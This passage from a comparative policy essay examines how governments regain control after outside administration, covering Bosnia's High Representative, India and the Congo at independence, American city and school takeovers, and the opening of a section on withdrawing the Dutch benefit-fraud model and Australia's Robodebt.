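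Brčko, a district in north-eastern Bosnia that belongs to both entities, does not fit Knaus and Martin's argument well. It had its own international supervisor, who could also impose laws and did so extensively until the Steering Board suspended the supervision in 2012. Federalna's *Izvješće visokog predstavnika UN-u* (2026), a Bosnian broadcaster's summary of the High Representative's latest report to the United Nations, describes a generally positive trend in Brčko, where the authorities are working on local reforms and infrastructure. It also describes blocked state institutions with unfilled posts and few new laws. Brčko is tiny and received a great deal of attention, so it may not be a model for a country, but heavy intervention there did not leave behind politicians who cannot govern.

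Domestic institutions have also taken over work that only the High Representative once did. In March 1999 Westendorp removed the president of Republika Srpska, Nikola Poplašen, by decree. In February 2025 Bosnia's state court convicted one of Poplašen's successors, Milorad Dodik, of defying the High Representative's decisions, sentenced him to a year in prison and barred him from political office for six years. According to Security Council Report, Republika Srpska's assembly then appointed an acting president and repealed several laws that the Constitutional Court had annulled. The election commission threw out the results from 136 polling stations in the election to replace Dodik and repeated the vote there.

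The two kinds of authority remain hard to separate, since Schmidt had written the offence into the criminal code by decree in 2023. American diplomacy also helped to calm the dispute, and the United States lifted its sanctions on Dodik that October. Still, prosecutors, judges and election officials enforced a ruling against the most powerful politician in Republika Srpska, and the entity backed down. Bosnia evidently lacks political agreement more than expertise. Its courts and election officials can do difficult work, but its parties still disagree about whether the state should have much power at all.

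### The conditions for closing the office

In 2006 the Steering Board planned to close the office the following year, then changed its mind as politics worsened. In February 2008 it replaced the date with a list known as "5+2". The five objectives are:

- a lasting division of state property among the levels of government;
- the same for military property;
- full implementation of the arbitration award that made Brčko a self-governing district;
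- stable public finances for the state;
- a secure rule of law.

The two conditions are that Bosnia sign a Stabilisation and Association Agreement with the EU, which it did in June 2008, and that the Steering Board judge that the country fully complies with Dayton.

Eighteen years later, the list is still incomplete. According to Federalna's summary, the High Representative found no progress on it between April and October 2026. The open priorities include state and military property, reliable funding for state institutions, and laws needed for EU membership. Property is the hardest item. Much of the land and many of the buildings in question belonged to Bosnia or Yugoslavia before the war, and a ban that Ashdown imposed in 2005 stops governments from disposing of them until a state law settles who owns what. Republika Srpska claims the property on its territory and ignores the Constitutional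 Court's rulings on the subject. Meanwhile, investment projects across the country cannot go ahead.

The exit test gives the wrong people control over the exit. Leaders of Republika Srpska want the office closed, but to close it they would have to concede on property. Parties that see the office as protection against secession have little reason to hurry. *Uoči sjednice Vijeća sigurnosti UN-a* (Škrijelj, 2026) reports that Republika Srpska's government has asked the UN Security Council to drop "5+2" permanently. The last condition also leaves the decision to foreign governments that disagree with each other. Kosovo's vague "standards" had similar faults. Washington, D.C., by contrast, regained control of its finances after balancing its budget four years in a row, which anyone could check.

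### A vacancy at the top

Schmidt announced his resignation on 11 May 2026. His office called it a personal decision, but an AFP report carried by BSS, *US diplomat named acting Bosnia top envoy* (2026), quotes him describing "huge and unexpected" pressure from Washington. The United States wanted to keep the post but have the next High Representative hand power to Bosnian institutions. Its candidate was the Italian diplomat Antonio Zanardi Landi, while Britain and Germany backed the French diplomat René Troccaz.

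The Steering Board failed to choose between them at a two-day meeting that ended on 4 June, and again at the end of the month. On 30 June it named Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, acting High Representative from 1 July and gave itself until 14 July to find a successor. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Vijeće za provođenje mira u BiH i dalje bez dogovora* reported that the 14 July meeting, the third on the subject, also ended without a decision.

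Crishock's authority is less clear than Schmidt's was. Federalna's *PIC imenovao Louisa J. Crishocka za vršioca dužnosti visokog predstavnika za BiH* (2026) reports that the Board's terms require him to protect earlier decisions against any challenge, with the Board's express authorisation and guidance. The reported terms do not mention new laws. Crishock says he holds the full mandate. Russia's foreign ministry replied on 12 July that Dayton provides for no acting High Representative and that the Security Council must approve any appointment.

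The country held a general election on 4 October under this arrangement. Electronic voter identification and ballot scanners, which Schmidt had required by decree in 2024, worked without major trouble across the whole country for the first time, and manual recounts found only slight differences. Turnout still fell to 42%, from just over 50% in 2022, though cleaner elections may raise trust later.

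Most Security Council members still supported the office and its executive powers at a debate on 30 October, according to Glas Slavonije's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (2026). The Council also voted unanimously to keep the EU's peacekeeping force in Bosnia for another year. Bosnian leaders were less supportive. Dodik, who still leads his party, called for the office to be abolished, and Borjana Krišto, the HDZ BiH politician who chairs the state government, said that elected representatives of all three peoples should take responsibility for decisions.

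The Americans and Europeans still backed rival candidates when the Steering Board met again on 1 and 2 December, and the board appointed nobody. Federalna's *Crishock nakon sjednice PIC-a* (2026) reports that Crishock will stay until the board appoints someone. He called a state property law an urgent duty of the Bosnian parliament and gave no sign that he would impose one.

He was similarly restrained about the Constitutional Court, which reserves three of its nine seats for foreign judges. Republika Srpska's assembly has demanded that they leave. Crishock answered that anyone who wants to change the court should propose a constitutional amendment in parliament, and he urged the assembly to fill the vacant seats it is responsible for. Leaving those seats empty has made the court more dependent on its foreign judges.

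## India and the Congo: colonial rule with and without trained successors

Bosnia has experienced judges, tax officials and election staff, and its troubles come mostly from political disagreement. Colonies varied far more in how many trained people they had when their foreign rulers left. India in 1947 had several hundred senior administrators of its own and a vast junior staff, while the Belgian Congo in 1960 had almost nobody who had held a senior post. India's government kept working through appalling violence. The Congo's government lost control of its army within a week of independence.

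The contrast suggests that a handback succeeds if the country has a successor cadre, people trained and experienced enough to take over when the administrator leaves. East Timor's shortage of qualified judges also supports this idea. But India and the Congo also differed in their mineral wealth, their history before colonial rule and the interest that outside powers took in them, and any of these might explain the different outcomes instead.

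### How Indians joined the service that ruled them

The Indian Civil Service (ICS), a corps of about a thousand officials, headed the administration of British India, which had more than 300 million people. Its members ran the districts, sat as judges and filled the senior posts in the provinces and the capital.

Indians could in principle join the Indian Civil Service from the 1850s, when a competitive examination open to all British subjects replaced appointment by patronage. But candidates had to sit it in London, and the first Indian to pass, Satyendranath Tagore, did so in 1863. Half a century later about 95% of the service was still European. The First World War changed this, partly because fewer young Britons wanted the job afterwards. Indians took 44% of new appointments between 1915 and 1924, and from 1922 they could sit the examination in India. In 1924 a commission under Lord Lee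 recommended that Indians make up 60% of future entrants, a third of them through promotion from the provincial services.

By March 1946 the Indian Civil Service (ICS) had 629 Indian members and 560 Europeans, according to a minister's answer in the British Parliament (Hansard, 1946). A count for 1947 gives lower totals but almost the same Indian share, slightly over half. Indians already did nearly all the work in the lower ranks. Of some 500,000 officers in the civil services as a whole, only 2,000 to 3,000 were European. Britain was still advertising for British recruits to the ICS in spring 1946, with a warning that their appointments might end at any time.

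The Indianisation of the civil service took about thirty years once it began in earnest. An Indian who joined in 1920 had served for 27 years by independence and had probably run a district, experience that no training course could have provided.

Indian politicians had less practice at governing. Elected ministries took over the provinces in 1937, and the Indian National Congress, the main independence party, came to govern eight of the eleven. Its ministers ran schools, health, policing and land revenue, with Indian Civil Service officers working under them. British governors kept emergency powers, and the viceroy kept defence and foreign affairs. The Congress ministries resigned in late 1939, after little more than two years in office, because the viceroy had taken India into the Second World War without consulting them. Many of the same people returned to office in 1946.

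Some Indians gained experience even in diplomacy, which a colony was not supposed to conduct. *The Indian Civil Service and Indian Foreign Policy, 1923–1961* (Das Gupta, 2021) describes a government department, staffed mostly by Indians, that sent agents to Ceylon, Malaya and South Africa to defend the interests of Indian migrants. Girja Shankar Bajpai, the ICS officer who became its central figure, picked promising younger officials and trained them in foreign affairs. When India set up its own foreign service in 1947, ICS officers filled all the higher ranks. Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, had followed world politics for years but, in Das Gupta's account, still had to learn on the job and relied heavily on these officials.

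### Independence and Partition

After independence, India kept the districts, the courts and most of the laws. It also kept the idea of an elite service recruited by examination, under a new name, the Indian Administrative Service. Nearly all the European members left. The Indian members stayed, although some had jailed nationalists who were now their ministers. The last of them in an administrative post retired in 1980.

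Even so, the transfer was violent. Britain divided the country into India and Pakistan in August 1947 and published the new border two days after independence. Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs attacked each other across Punjab and, on a smaller scale, Bengal. Estimates of the dead range from about 200,000 to 2 million, and some 12 to 15 million people fled their homes. Trained officials could not prevent this, and in Punjab the police and administration themselves split along religious lines. But trained officials did keep a government running afterwards. That government resettled millions of refugees and held a general election in 1951–52 with more than 170 million eligible voters. Sukumar Sen, an ICS officer, organised the election.

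India also kept using foreigners where it lacked senior people of its own. In March 1947 about 1,600 Europeans still served in the higher civil services, including 350 in the police, according to Hansard (1947). The army depended on them much more. A later answer in Hansard lists 10,184 British officers serving with the Indian Army on 1 June, ten weeks before independence. Most soon went home, but a British general commanded the army until January 1949 and a British admiral commanded the navy until 1958.

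Pakistan began with far fewer trained administrators. Only 101 of the 980 ICS officers counted in 1947 were Muslim, and not all of them chose Pakistan. The new state also had to set up a central government in Karachi almost from nothing. Its administration survived, but former colonial officials soon held the highest political offices without winning an election, and the army seized power in 1958. A few trained administrators were evidently enough to keep the administration running, but they could not replace strong parties and a parliament, and may have made it harder for either to develop.

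### The Congo's first two weeks

Belgium took over the Congo in 1908, after King Leopold II had ruled it as his personal possession for 23 years. The colony had many primary schools, mostly run by missionaries, but no university until 1954. Estimates of the number of Congolese university graduates at independence range from 16 to about 30, in a population of about 14 million. The number of Congolese in senior civil service posts is usually put at three, out of nearly 5,000. These counts leave out many clerks, medical assistants and priests, who were skilled but had never run a department. According to a United Nations report on the organisation's first year of civilian work in the Congo, the Belgians had held a virtual monopoly of posts that needed administrative or technical skill.

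Belgium had expected to stay in the Congo for decades, but riots in the capital, Léopoldville, in January 1959 led it to decide to leave. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *United Nations Operation in the Congo (UNOC)* describes the decision as rushed and says it did nothing to prepare the population. A year after the riots, a conference in Brussels set independence for 30 June 1960. Belgian officials and officers were to stay on and work for Congolese ministers, so that the lack of successors would not matter immediately.

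The plan lasted five days. The army, the Force Publique, had about 25,000 men and no Congolese officers. Belgium had recently promoted ten soldiers to adjutant, still below officer rank. When the soldiers asked for better prospects, their Belgian commander, Émile Janssens, told them that independence would change nothing in the army. On 5 July the garrisons at Léopoldville and Thysville mutinied. Some soldiers attacked Europeans, and thousands of Belgians fled, including most of the officials. Belgium sent in troops on 10 July without the Congolese government's consent. The next day Katanga, the mining province in the south-east, declared independence with Belgian support.

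The lack of successors left nobody to do the work after the Belgians fled. It had also helped to make them flee, since the soldiers mutinied largely because none of them could become an officer. Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba dismissed Janssens and replaced the Belgian officers with Congolese, most of them former sergeants. One of the new leaders was Joseph-Désiré Mobutu, who used the army to push Lumumba aside that September.

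### Emergency staff and slow training

The Congolese government asked the UN for help on 12 July, and the first troops arrived within days. Civilian specialists followed, to run services that would otherwise have stopped. The United Nations report gives unusually exact figures for some of these:

- Almost 100 Belgian technicians had kept civil aviation running, and only a handful stayed. The UN took over air traffic services at Léopoldville's airport on 27 July, and at eight more airports by the following May.
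- The weather service had 61 foreign specialists before independence and 18 after the July disturbances.
- The central government spent about 10.5 billion Congolese francs in its first year and took in about 4 billion. The central bank covered 90% of the deficit.

A shortage of training explains only part of this. The number of local observers in the weather service fell from 280 to 129 by June 1961. Many had been working outside their home regions and left because of ethnic hostility. Much of the revenue was missing because Katanga had stopped paying. Private companies, by contrast, mostly kept their organisation intact, although half or more of salaried workers had lost their jobs in several provinces.

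Some Belgians came back that autumn. According to the UN report, those who returned to the civil aviation directorate used their influence to discourage the Congolese from accepting UN advice. The UN was competing with them to advise the Congolese, so its account may be one-sided, but it raises the problem that a government may need its former administrators' knowledge without being sure of their loyalty.

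Training replacements took years. By June 1961 about 1,000 Congolese had enrolled in UN courses in the country and another 90 had gone abroad. Many of the courses tried to prepare existing staff for jobs well above the ones they had trained for. The medical assistants whom the World Health Organization sent to France already had years of clinical experience, but still needed about three more years to qualify as doctors. According to United Nations Peacekeeping, the number of civilian experts peaked at about 2,000 in 1963–64, so the Congo was using more UN experts four years after independence than during its first emergency.

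### Indian and British officers in the 1918 pandemic

Trained successors could keep a state running and still do the job worse than the people they replaced. The economist Guo Xu tested this in *Bureaucratic Representation and State Responsiveness during Times of Crisis* (2023), using the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed between 10 and 20 million people in India. Xu matched personnel records with death statistics for 1,271 towns between 1910 and 1925. Senior officers moved between districts, so a town might have a British officer in one year and an Indian in another. Xu also compared towns on either side of a district border, where the climate and the spread of the disease should have been similar.

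During the 1918 flu pandemic, deaths were 15 percentage points lower in towns under Indian officers than in those under British officers. Scroll.in reported that the two groups of towns had similar death rates before and after the pandemic, so it is unlikely that the Indians simply had healthier districts. The Indian officers were no better qualified, but they increased relief spending by twice as much as the British during the deadly second wave. In ThePrint's *In 1918 Flu, towns with Indian officers saw 15% less deaths*, Xu and Ridhi Thukral attribute the difference largely to local knowledge, which helped the Indian officers organise relief with charities and religious bodies. Most British recruits had never seen India before their first posting, and many spoke the local languages poorly. The gap was widest among officers appointed just before the pandemic, as one would expect if the British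 learned with time.

Few Indians had reached this rank by 1918, and those who had still worked with British superiors in a British system. The result is about replacing one officer with another, a much smaller change than handing over a government. But it shows that a service can replace an outsider without losing any competence, even at the start, if the successor has had the same training.

### What direct rule left in the districts

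Hereditary princes governed about 45% of India's territory and 23% of its population, and the ICS ran the rest. Britain controlled the princes' defence and foreign policy but mostly left them to manage schools, roads and taxes. Both kinds of territory came under the same Indian administration after 1947, so researchers can compare them to study the effects of decades of direct British rule.

Simply comparing directly ruled districts with princely states would mislead, because the British tended to annex the better farmland. Iyer (2010), in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, avoids this problem by using the Doctrine of Lapse. Under this policy, between 1848 and 1856, the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, refused to recognise adopted heirs and annexed princely states whose rulers died without a natural one. Whether a prince died without a natural heir in those eight years should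 have had little direct effect on how many roads his territory had a century later. Eight states had a ruler who died this way, and Britain kept four of them, which cover 16 modern districts.

Iyer's method, known as instrumental variables, divides one difference by another:

effect of direct rule = difference in outcome ÷ difference in the chance of direct rule

In districts where such a death occurred, the share of villages with a good road was 13.4 percentage points lower than in other districts that Britain had not annexed by 1847, and direct rule was 67 percentage points more likely. Dividing 13.4 by 0.67 shows that direct rule lowered the share of villages with a good road by about 20 percentage points, when the average was 43%. By the same method, directly ruled districts had 37% fewer villages with a middle school and 70% fewer with a basic health post. These figures come from the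 1981 and 1991 censuses and cover 163 districts.

These large estimates rest on only four annexed states. When Iyer applied a test better suited to small samples, the overall gap in services was only just significant, with a p-value of 0.05. On the other hand, rulers' deaths without an heir after 1858, when Britain no longer annexed states for that reason, had no significant overall effect on services.

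Iyer's most likely explanation is that princes were more accountable than British officials. Britain removed princes who governed badly enough to provoke widespread protest, and 21 of the 71 states in the data had a ruler deposed between 1858 and 1947. Those 21 states did no better than the British districts. British officials who governed badly were usually just transferred, and in 1936 two-thirds of district officers had been in their posts for less than a year. The ICS gave India continuity, but the areas it ran directly ended up with fewer services than the areas it left to the princes, which qualifies the case for using it as a model.

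The differences faded eventually. Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, repeated the analysis with two later censuses.

| Effect of direct rule on the share of villages with each service, in percentage points | 1991 | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle school | −8.8 | −8.0 | −0.6 |
| High school | −6.8 | −4.2 | −8.1 |
| Basic health post | −6.3 | −5.0 | −2.9 |
| Road | −20.4 | −10.4 | +0.6 |

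Iyer and Weir conclude that the gaps had closed by 2001, because none of these estimates differed significantly from zero that year. That seems too early for middle schools, where the estimate had hardly changed but had become less precise. By 2011, 64 years after independence, the gaps in middle schools and roads had closed. Iyer and Weir credit programmes aimed at the places with the fewest services, though they did not test the programmes separately. Other colonial legacies lasted longer. Crop yields in 1988–2011 were still about 20% higher in districts where the British had not collected land tax through landlords.

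### Notice, foreign powers, minerals and older states

India had an advantage over the Congo because it had been preparing for self-government since the First World War, however grudgingly on Britain's side. It had hardly more notice of independence than the Congo, which had five months. In February 1947 Britain promised to leave India by June 1948, and on 3 June it moved the date up to August 1947, ten weeks away. A few more years would have helped the Congo avoid collapse only if Belgium had used them to promote Congolese.

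Cold War intervention came too late to explain the collapse. The soldiers mutinied before the United States or the Soviet Union had done much in the country, and the officials had fled before Lumumba asked Moscow for aircraft. But foreign interference helps explain why the crisis lasted so long. According to a United Nations summary, the Security Council called in February 1961 for the removal of Belgian and other foreign soldiers, mercenaries and political advisers outside UN command. Lumumba had been murdered in Katanga a month earlier. Katanga's secession continued until January 1963, and ending it took a UN force that numbered nearly 20,000 at its peak.

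Katanga's minerals had supplied much of the Congo's revenue and foreign exchange, and they made the province's secession worth backing. Better-trained officials in Léopoldville could not have collected taxes there while foreign-led troops held the province. India faced a milder version of this problem when Hyderabad, the largest princely state, refused to join. The Indian army occupied Hyderabad within a week in September 1948. India could do this because its army obeyed the government and no foreign power sent troops to defend Hyderabad.

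The effect of older traditions of government is harder to separate from that of the cadre. The British in India took over a tax administration from the Mughal emperors, and many Indian Civil Service recruits came from families that had held office for generations. The Congo had had substantial kingdoms, such as Kongo and Luba, but none had ever governed the whole territory, and colonial rule had reduced their kings to minor agents. Pakistan shared India's traditions and still came under military rule, so such traditions do not guarantee civilian government.

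Botswana, a third case, became independent from Britain in 1966 with only about two dozen university graduates. This was fewer per head than India had, but Botswana was a far smaller country than the Congo. It kept many British officials in their posts while it trained its own, and it has held regular elections ever since. Its chiefdoms' long tradition of public assemblies probably helped, and it found diamonds soon after independence without falling into conflict over them. A country can apparently start with very few trained successors if the outsiders leave gradually and its own government is in charge of them. The Congo had planned a similar transition, but the mutiny drove the Belgians out before it could happen.

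The Congo's later history also suggests that trained people are not enough. Mobutu took full power in November 1965 and held it until 1997. The universities produced thousands of graduates in those years, so the country had people who could have run a working administration, but Mobutu had little interest in one. Roads and clinics decayed, and many officials went unpaid for months.

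## American cities and school districts returned to local control

American states sometimes suspend the elected government of a city that cannot pay its bills, or of a school district whose pupils do badly. They can do this because cities and districts have only the powers their state gives them. Congress has similar authority over Washington, D.C., and over territories such as Puerto Rico. None of these places had just come out of a war, and all had trained accountants, working courts and a richer government above them. Auditors and credit rating agencies followed their finances throughout, so the evidence on recovery is better than for the former colonies.

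The outsider may be a control board or an emergency manager. A control board is a small appointed panel. The mayor and council keep working, but they need the board's approval for budgets, borrowing and large contracts. An emergency manager is one person who takes over the powers of the mayor and council. Under a 2012 Michigan law, a manager can change union contracts, sell city property and pass local laws, and elected officials keep only the duties the manager leaves them.

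### Washington's control board

Washington had elected its own government for only twenty years when it ran out of money. Bouker (2008) recounts in *The D.C. Revitalization Act* that the city had an accumulated deficit of $722 million by 1995. Rating agencies had cut its bonds to "junk", a grade that means a serious risk of default, and it could not pay its suppliers. About 53,000 residents had left since 1990. In April 1995 Congress created a control board with authority over the city's budget, borrowing and contracts.

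The board reviewed more than 1,500 contracts, blocked spending that the council had approved, and dismissed the head of the schools. But after 20 months it admitted to only "marginal progress". The schools did not obviously benefit either, and in 1997 they opened three weeks late because of roof repairs.

The board came to think that mismanagement was only part of the problem. Washington paid for courts, prisons and other services that a state would normally fund, yet Congress did not let it tax commuters' income. The pension debt it had inherited from the federal government had also grown from $2 billion to $5 billion, about as much as the city's annual budget. In August 1997 Congress took over the pension debt, the cost of the courts and responsibility for serious offenders. In return the city lost an annual federal payment of $660 million. Bouker estimates that the federal government took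 on costs of over $1 billion a year, so by 2008 the city was at least $340 million a year better off.

Congress also moved nine city departments from the mayor's control to the board's. The board gave up this control early because its second chair, the economist Alice Rivlin, wanted "a city that can run itself well without a board". In November 1998 voters elected Anthony Williams as mayor, and Rivlin soon gave him control of the departments. Williams had been the city's chief financial officer under the board, so he already had experience managing the city's finances, the hardest part of the job.

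The D.C. Council's *§ 47–392.09. Control periods described* sets out the test for ending the board's control. The city had to be able to borrow at reasonable interest rates and keep its spending within its revenue for four years in a row. It ran surpluses from 1997 to 2000 and regained investment-grade ratings from all three main agencies, according to DC Appleseed's *After the Control Board* (2001). The board suspended itself on 30 September 2001. The board itself had to certify that the city had met the test, but four years of audited accounts left far less room for dispute than Bosnia's "5+2" conditions do.

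The same law lists seven events that would bring the board back, including missing a payroll, defaulting on a loan and failing to pay pension contributions, but the board has not returned in 25 years. A single unbalanced budget is not one of the seven, so the elected government has room for ordinary mistakes.

Washington regained its powers before it had fixed all its problems. DC Appleseed reports that auditors found more than 1,500 bank accounts scattered across the government in 2001, and that the city could not reliably report what it spent on trash collection. But the city kept the independent finance office that Congress had created along with the board. The chief financial officer, who heads the office, estimates the revenue that limits each budget. The mayor can dismiss the officer only for cause and with the approval of two-thirds of the council.

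That office still restrains politicians. In June 2026 the chief financial officer, Glen Lee, warned the council that using reserves to support spending would make its budget unbalanced (NOTUS, *D.C. Council Passes Budget, but Fight With CFO Continues*). The mayor then refused to sign the budget, complaining that the council had undone her plan to avoid an $837 million "fiscal cliff" (Washington Examiner, *Bowser refuses to sign budget after DC Council undoes her spending reductions*, 2026). Congress has also kept its power over the city, and *DC vs. Congress in new tax fight* (Sowers, 2026) describes a proposal that would stop Washington from raising taxes without congressional approval.

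### Detroit's bankruptcy and release

Detroit had 1.8 million people in 1950 and about 700,000 in March 2013, when Michigan's governor appointed the bankruptcy lawyer Kevyn Orr as its emergency manager. The city was about $12 billion in debt, according to WKAR (2018), a Michigan public broadcaster. Around 40% of its street lights did not work. Orr filed for bankruptcy that July, and the city left bankruptcy in December 2014 after restructuring about $7 billion of debt, according to the Associated Press' *Detroit Released From State Oversight*. Many retired city workers lost part of their pensions and most of their health coverage. Charitable foundations, the state and the city's art museum raised over $800 million to limit the pension cuts and save the art collection from sale.

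Elected officials began taking work back well before Detroit's bankruptcy ended. Mike Duggan became mayor in January 2014, and Orr let him run most departments, but not the police or the finances. Michigan law allowed a city council to remove its emergency manager after 18 months. Detroit's council did so in September 2014, and Orr stayed only to finish the bankruptcy.

For the next three years, a state commission had to approve the city's budgets and major contracts, according to the City of Detroit's *State Financial Review Commission approves waiver of active oversight* (2025). The commission gave up this power in April 2018, after three audited balanced budgets. Bloomberg's *Detroit Exits State Oversight as City Mounts Fiscal Recovery* notes that this was the earliest possible date and that nobody had expected Detroit to meet it. The commission must renew the release every year for ten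 years, so it can resume control if the city runs a deficit. It renewed the release again in 2025.

Duggan said in 2018 that elected leaders had "complete control of government functions" for the first time in four decades (KPBS, 2018). This was a slight exaggeration, because Detroit had agreed during the bankruptcy to lease its regional water and sewer system to a new authority for 40 years. Services improved, and the city had 65,000 new street lights by the end of 2016. Its estimated population grew in 2023 for the first time since the 1950s. Its credit recovered more slowly, and Moody's and S&P did not restore an investment-grade rating until 2024.

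The number of people voting for mayor did not recover in either city after self-government returned. In Washington, about 184,000 people voted in 1994, 140,000 in 1998 under the control board, and 132,000 in 2002 after the board had gone. In Detroit, about 135,000 voted in 2013, when Orr held most of the power, and about 95,000 in 2021, after that power had passed to Duggan. These figures are a poor measure of trust because the earlier elections were closer and Detroit was still losing people. But they suggest that returning power to elected officials is not enough to bring voters back.

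### Flint's water

Flint, a city of about 100,000 people north of Detroit, had four emergency managers between 2011 and 2015. In April 2014, the city stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began drawing from the Flint River to save money until a new pipeline opened. It did not add the chemicals that keep water from corroding pipes, and lead from the pipes got into people's tap water.

Residents complained within weeks about the colour, smell and taste. In October General Motors stopped using the water at its engine plant because it corroded the parts. In March 2015 the city council voted 7 to 1 to return to Detroit's water, but the manager, Jerry Ambrose, called the vote "incomprehensible" and overruled it. That September the paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha showed that the share of young children with high levels of lead in their blood had roughly doubled. Flint switched back in October,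 18 months after the change. Twelve people had died in an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease that investigators linked to the water.

Unelected government was not the only cause of Flint's water crisis. State regulators had wrongly advised the city that corrosion treatment could wait, and they would have given an elected mayor the same advice. Washington also had dangerous levels of lead in its water from 2001 to 2004, mostly after its control board had stopped operating, and most residents learned of it from a newspaper. But Flint's elected council had recognised the danger and voted to switch the water supply back seven months before it happened, and the council had no power to act. The 18-month limit on managers did not help, because none of Flint's managers served that long.

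### Newark and the studies of school takeovers

New Jersey took over Newark's schools in 1995, citing poor results and mismanagement. State-appointed superintendents ran them for more than two decades, while the local board could only advise. The state later began scoring districts on operations, finance, personnel, instruction and governance, and it returned control of each area to Newark when the district scored well enough. The board regained the last two areas in February 2018 and chose its own superintendent that year. The state went on monitoring the district until 2020.

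The gradual return gave the district practice in managing money and staff before it took charge of teaching. The scores also gave Newark a clear target, though the state did the scoring and decided how long to take. Results under state control were mixed. After a large programme of reforms began in 2011, supported by a $100 million gift from Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, pupils' yearly progress fell at first. By 2016 it had risen above its earlier level in English but had not changed significantly in mathematics. Few residents use the control they regained, and only about 3% of registered voters voted in the April 2022 school board election.

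One district cannot show whether takeovers improve teaching. Schueler and Bleiberg (2022), in *Evaluating Education Governance*, tracked every takeover in the country from the late 1980s to 2016 and studied test scores for the 35 that began between the school years 2010–11 and 2015–16. They compared these districts with similar ones in the same state that had kept local control. In simplified form, the calculation is

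effect = change in scores after takeover − change in comparison districts over the same years

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups, such as a harder state test. Chalkbeat's *Struggling schools don’t get a boost from state takeovers, study shows* reports that English scores generally fell in the first few years after a takeover, but that by the fourth year takeovers had no effect. Mathematics scores showed no clear effect at any point. Results varied widely around these averages, and Schueler said in the University of Virginia's *No Size Fits All in School District Takeovers* that takeovers worked best in the very lowest-performing districts. A later study by Schueler also found little gain nearly a decade after takeover, according to the Jacksonville Public Education Fund.

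Takeovers do more for school finances. Lyon, Bleiberg and Schueler (2022), in *Does Centralization Promote Fiscal Health?*, found that takeovers raised annual spending by roughly $2,000 per pupil after five years and improved the districts' financial condition. Most of the added money came from the state, and the districts spent it on employee benefits and paying off debt. Majority-Black districts, which states take over most often, rarely received more than a small share of the increase, according to Education Week's *State Takeovers of School Districts Still Happen. New Research Questions Their Value* (2024).

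The political scientist Domingo Morel used data on nearly 1,000 school districts to study how state takeovers shift political power. School board seats were among the first offices that Black politicians won in many American cities. Morel found that takeovers tended to reduce Black representation, and that Black communities were more likely than white ones to lose their elected board altogether. Latinos sometimes gained representation, as in Newark, where they had held little power on the old board before the state took over. An outside administrator can therefore open a local institution to people it had excluded, but a community that already governs itself mainly stands to lose power.

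### Puerto Rico's unfinished exit

Puerto Rico announced in 2015 that it could not pay debts of more than $70 billion. In 2016 Congress created an oversight board with power over the island's budgets and debt negotiations, and based the test for ending the board closely on Washington's. Puerto Rico must be able to borrow at reasonable rates and must balance its budget for four years in a row, using an accounting standard that generally counts spending when the government incurs it, even if it pays later. That standard has been a serious obstacle for a government whose audited accounts were often years late.

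The board has completed 12 debt restructurings, which removed more than $55 billion in payments over 40 years, according to the Associated Press' *Board offers $3B settlement to restructure Puerto Rico power company debt* (2026). The board puts the remaining debt at $37 billion, according to Morales (2026) in *Puerto Rico Debt and Oversight Board Explained*. But the public power company still owes more than $10 billion. In June 2026 the board offered $3 billion to the bondholders who had not settled, nearly twice its previous offer, without yet knowing where the money would come from. Gonzalez (2026), in *The Financial Oversight and Management Board defends its handling*, reports that in October the board accused them of using a contract dispute as a pretext to demand full payment.

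The elected government can balance its own budget, but it cannot make the bondholders settle, and lenders are unlikely to offer good terms while the power company is in default. It does not choose the board's members either. President Trump dismissed most of them in 2025, and *SCOTUS decisions could impact Puerto Rico board, PREPA restructuring* (Slavin, 2026) reports that two Supreme Court rulings could lead to a board that favours bondholders more. The board was still at work in late November, when it announced that it was reviewing a decision by the island's highest court to void a private company's contract extension with the power company (Financial Oversight and Management Board for Puerto Rico, *Statement*, 2026).

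### Administrators, debt relief and growth

Washington, Detroit and Puerto Rico all had an outside administrator and a great deal of financial help, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The three places differed more in their economies.

| | Washington | Detroit | Puerto Rico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside control began | 1995 | 2013 | 2016 |
| Main financial relief | $5 billion pension debt, plus the cost of courts and prisons | About $7 billion of debt restructured | More than $55 billion in payments over 40 years |
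| Economy during outside control | National boom | Steady national growth | Devastating hurricane in 2017, heavy emigration, later federal rebuilding money |
| Elected government regained financial control | 2001 | 2018 | Not by December 2026 |

Washington's first surplus came in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 1997, eight weeks after the relief became law. The city must therefore have balanced its budget that year mostly without the new money, through tighter spending and tax receipts from a strong economy. The relief mattered more in later years. Bouker cites an estimate that the pension debt would have reached $7 billion by 2004, and doubts that the city would have fully recovered if it had kept that debt.

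In Detroit the debt relief was probably decisive, since no plausible spending cut could have covered what the city owed. Orr arranged it, but Michigan's law also let elected officials file for bankruptcy if the governor approved. They might have moved more slowly, because they would have had to ask retired voters to accept smaller pensions, though most pensioners who voted on the final plan accepted it.

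Flint had managers but received no comparable relief and had little growth. Its managers closed the deficit largely by cutting staff and raising charges, and the city lost about a fifth of its population between 2010 and 2020. State monitoring of local finances without a takeover has had no effect on average. Outside control seems to do little for a government's finances unless it comes with money.

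The administrators' most lasting contribution was to the cities' financial expertise. Washington kept its independent finance office, and WDET's *Detroit Exits Most State Oversight* (2018) attributes Detroit's release partly to new financial controls and the people hired to run them. The finance staff in both cities went on to work for elected mayors.

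## The Netherlands and Australia: withdrawing automated systems from welfare offices

Governments have also taken work back from software. In 2019 the Dutch tax authority stopped using a model that picked out suspicious childcare benefit claims, and Australia stopped relying on a calculation, later known as Robodebt, to bill people for supposed welfare overpayments. The Dutch model gave officials a score and Robodebt did simple division, so neither system resembled a modern AI agent. Both offices also kept their human staff, and the systems ran for only a few years. The two cases are therefore weak evidence on whether people can relearn how to govern, but good evidence on what it takes to undo decisions that an automated system has shaped.

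### How the two systems worked

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and officials check later whether they were entitled to it. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), citing an Amnesty International investigation, describes the model that the tax authority used for these checks from 2013 to 2019. The self-learning model flagged claims as possibly fraudulent, treated dual nationality as a risk factor, and disproportionately singled out families with a migration background. An official then reviewed each flagged claim and decided what to do, without an explanation of its risk score.

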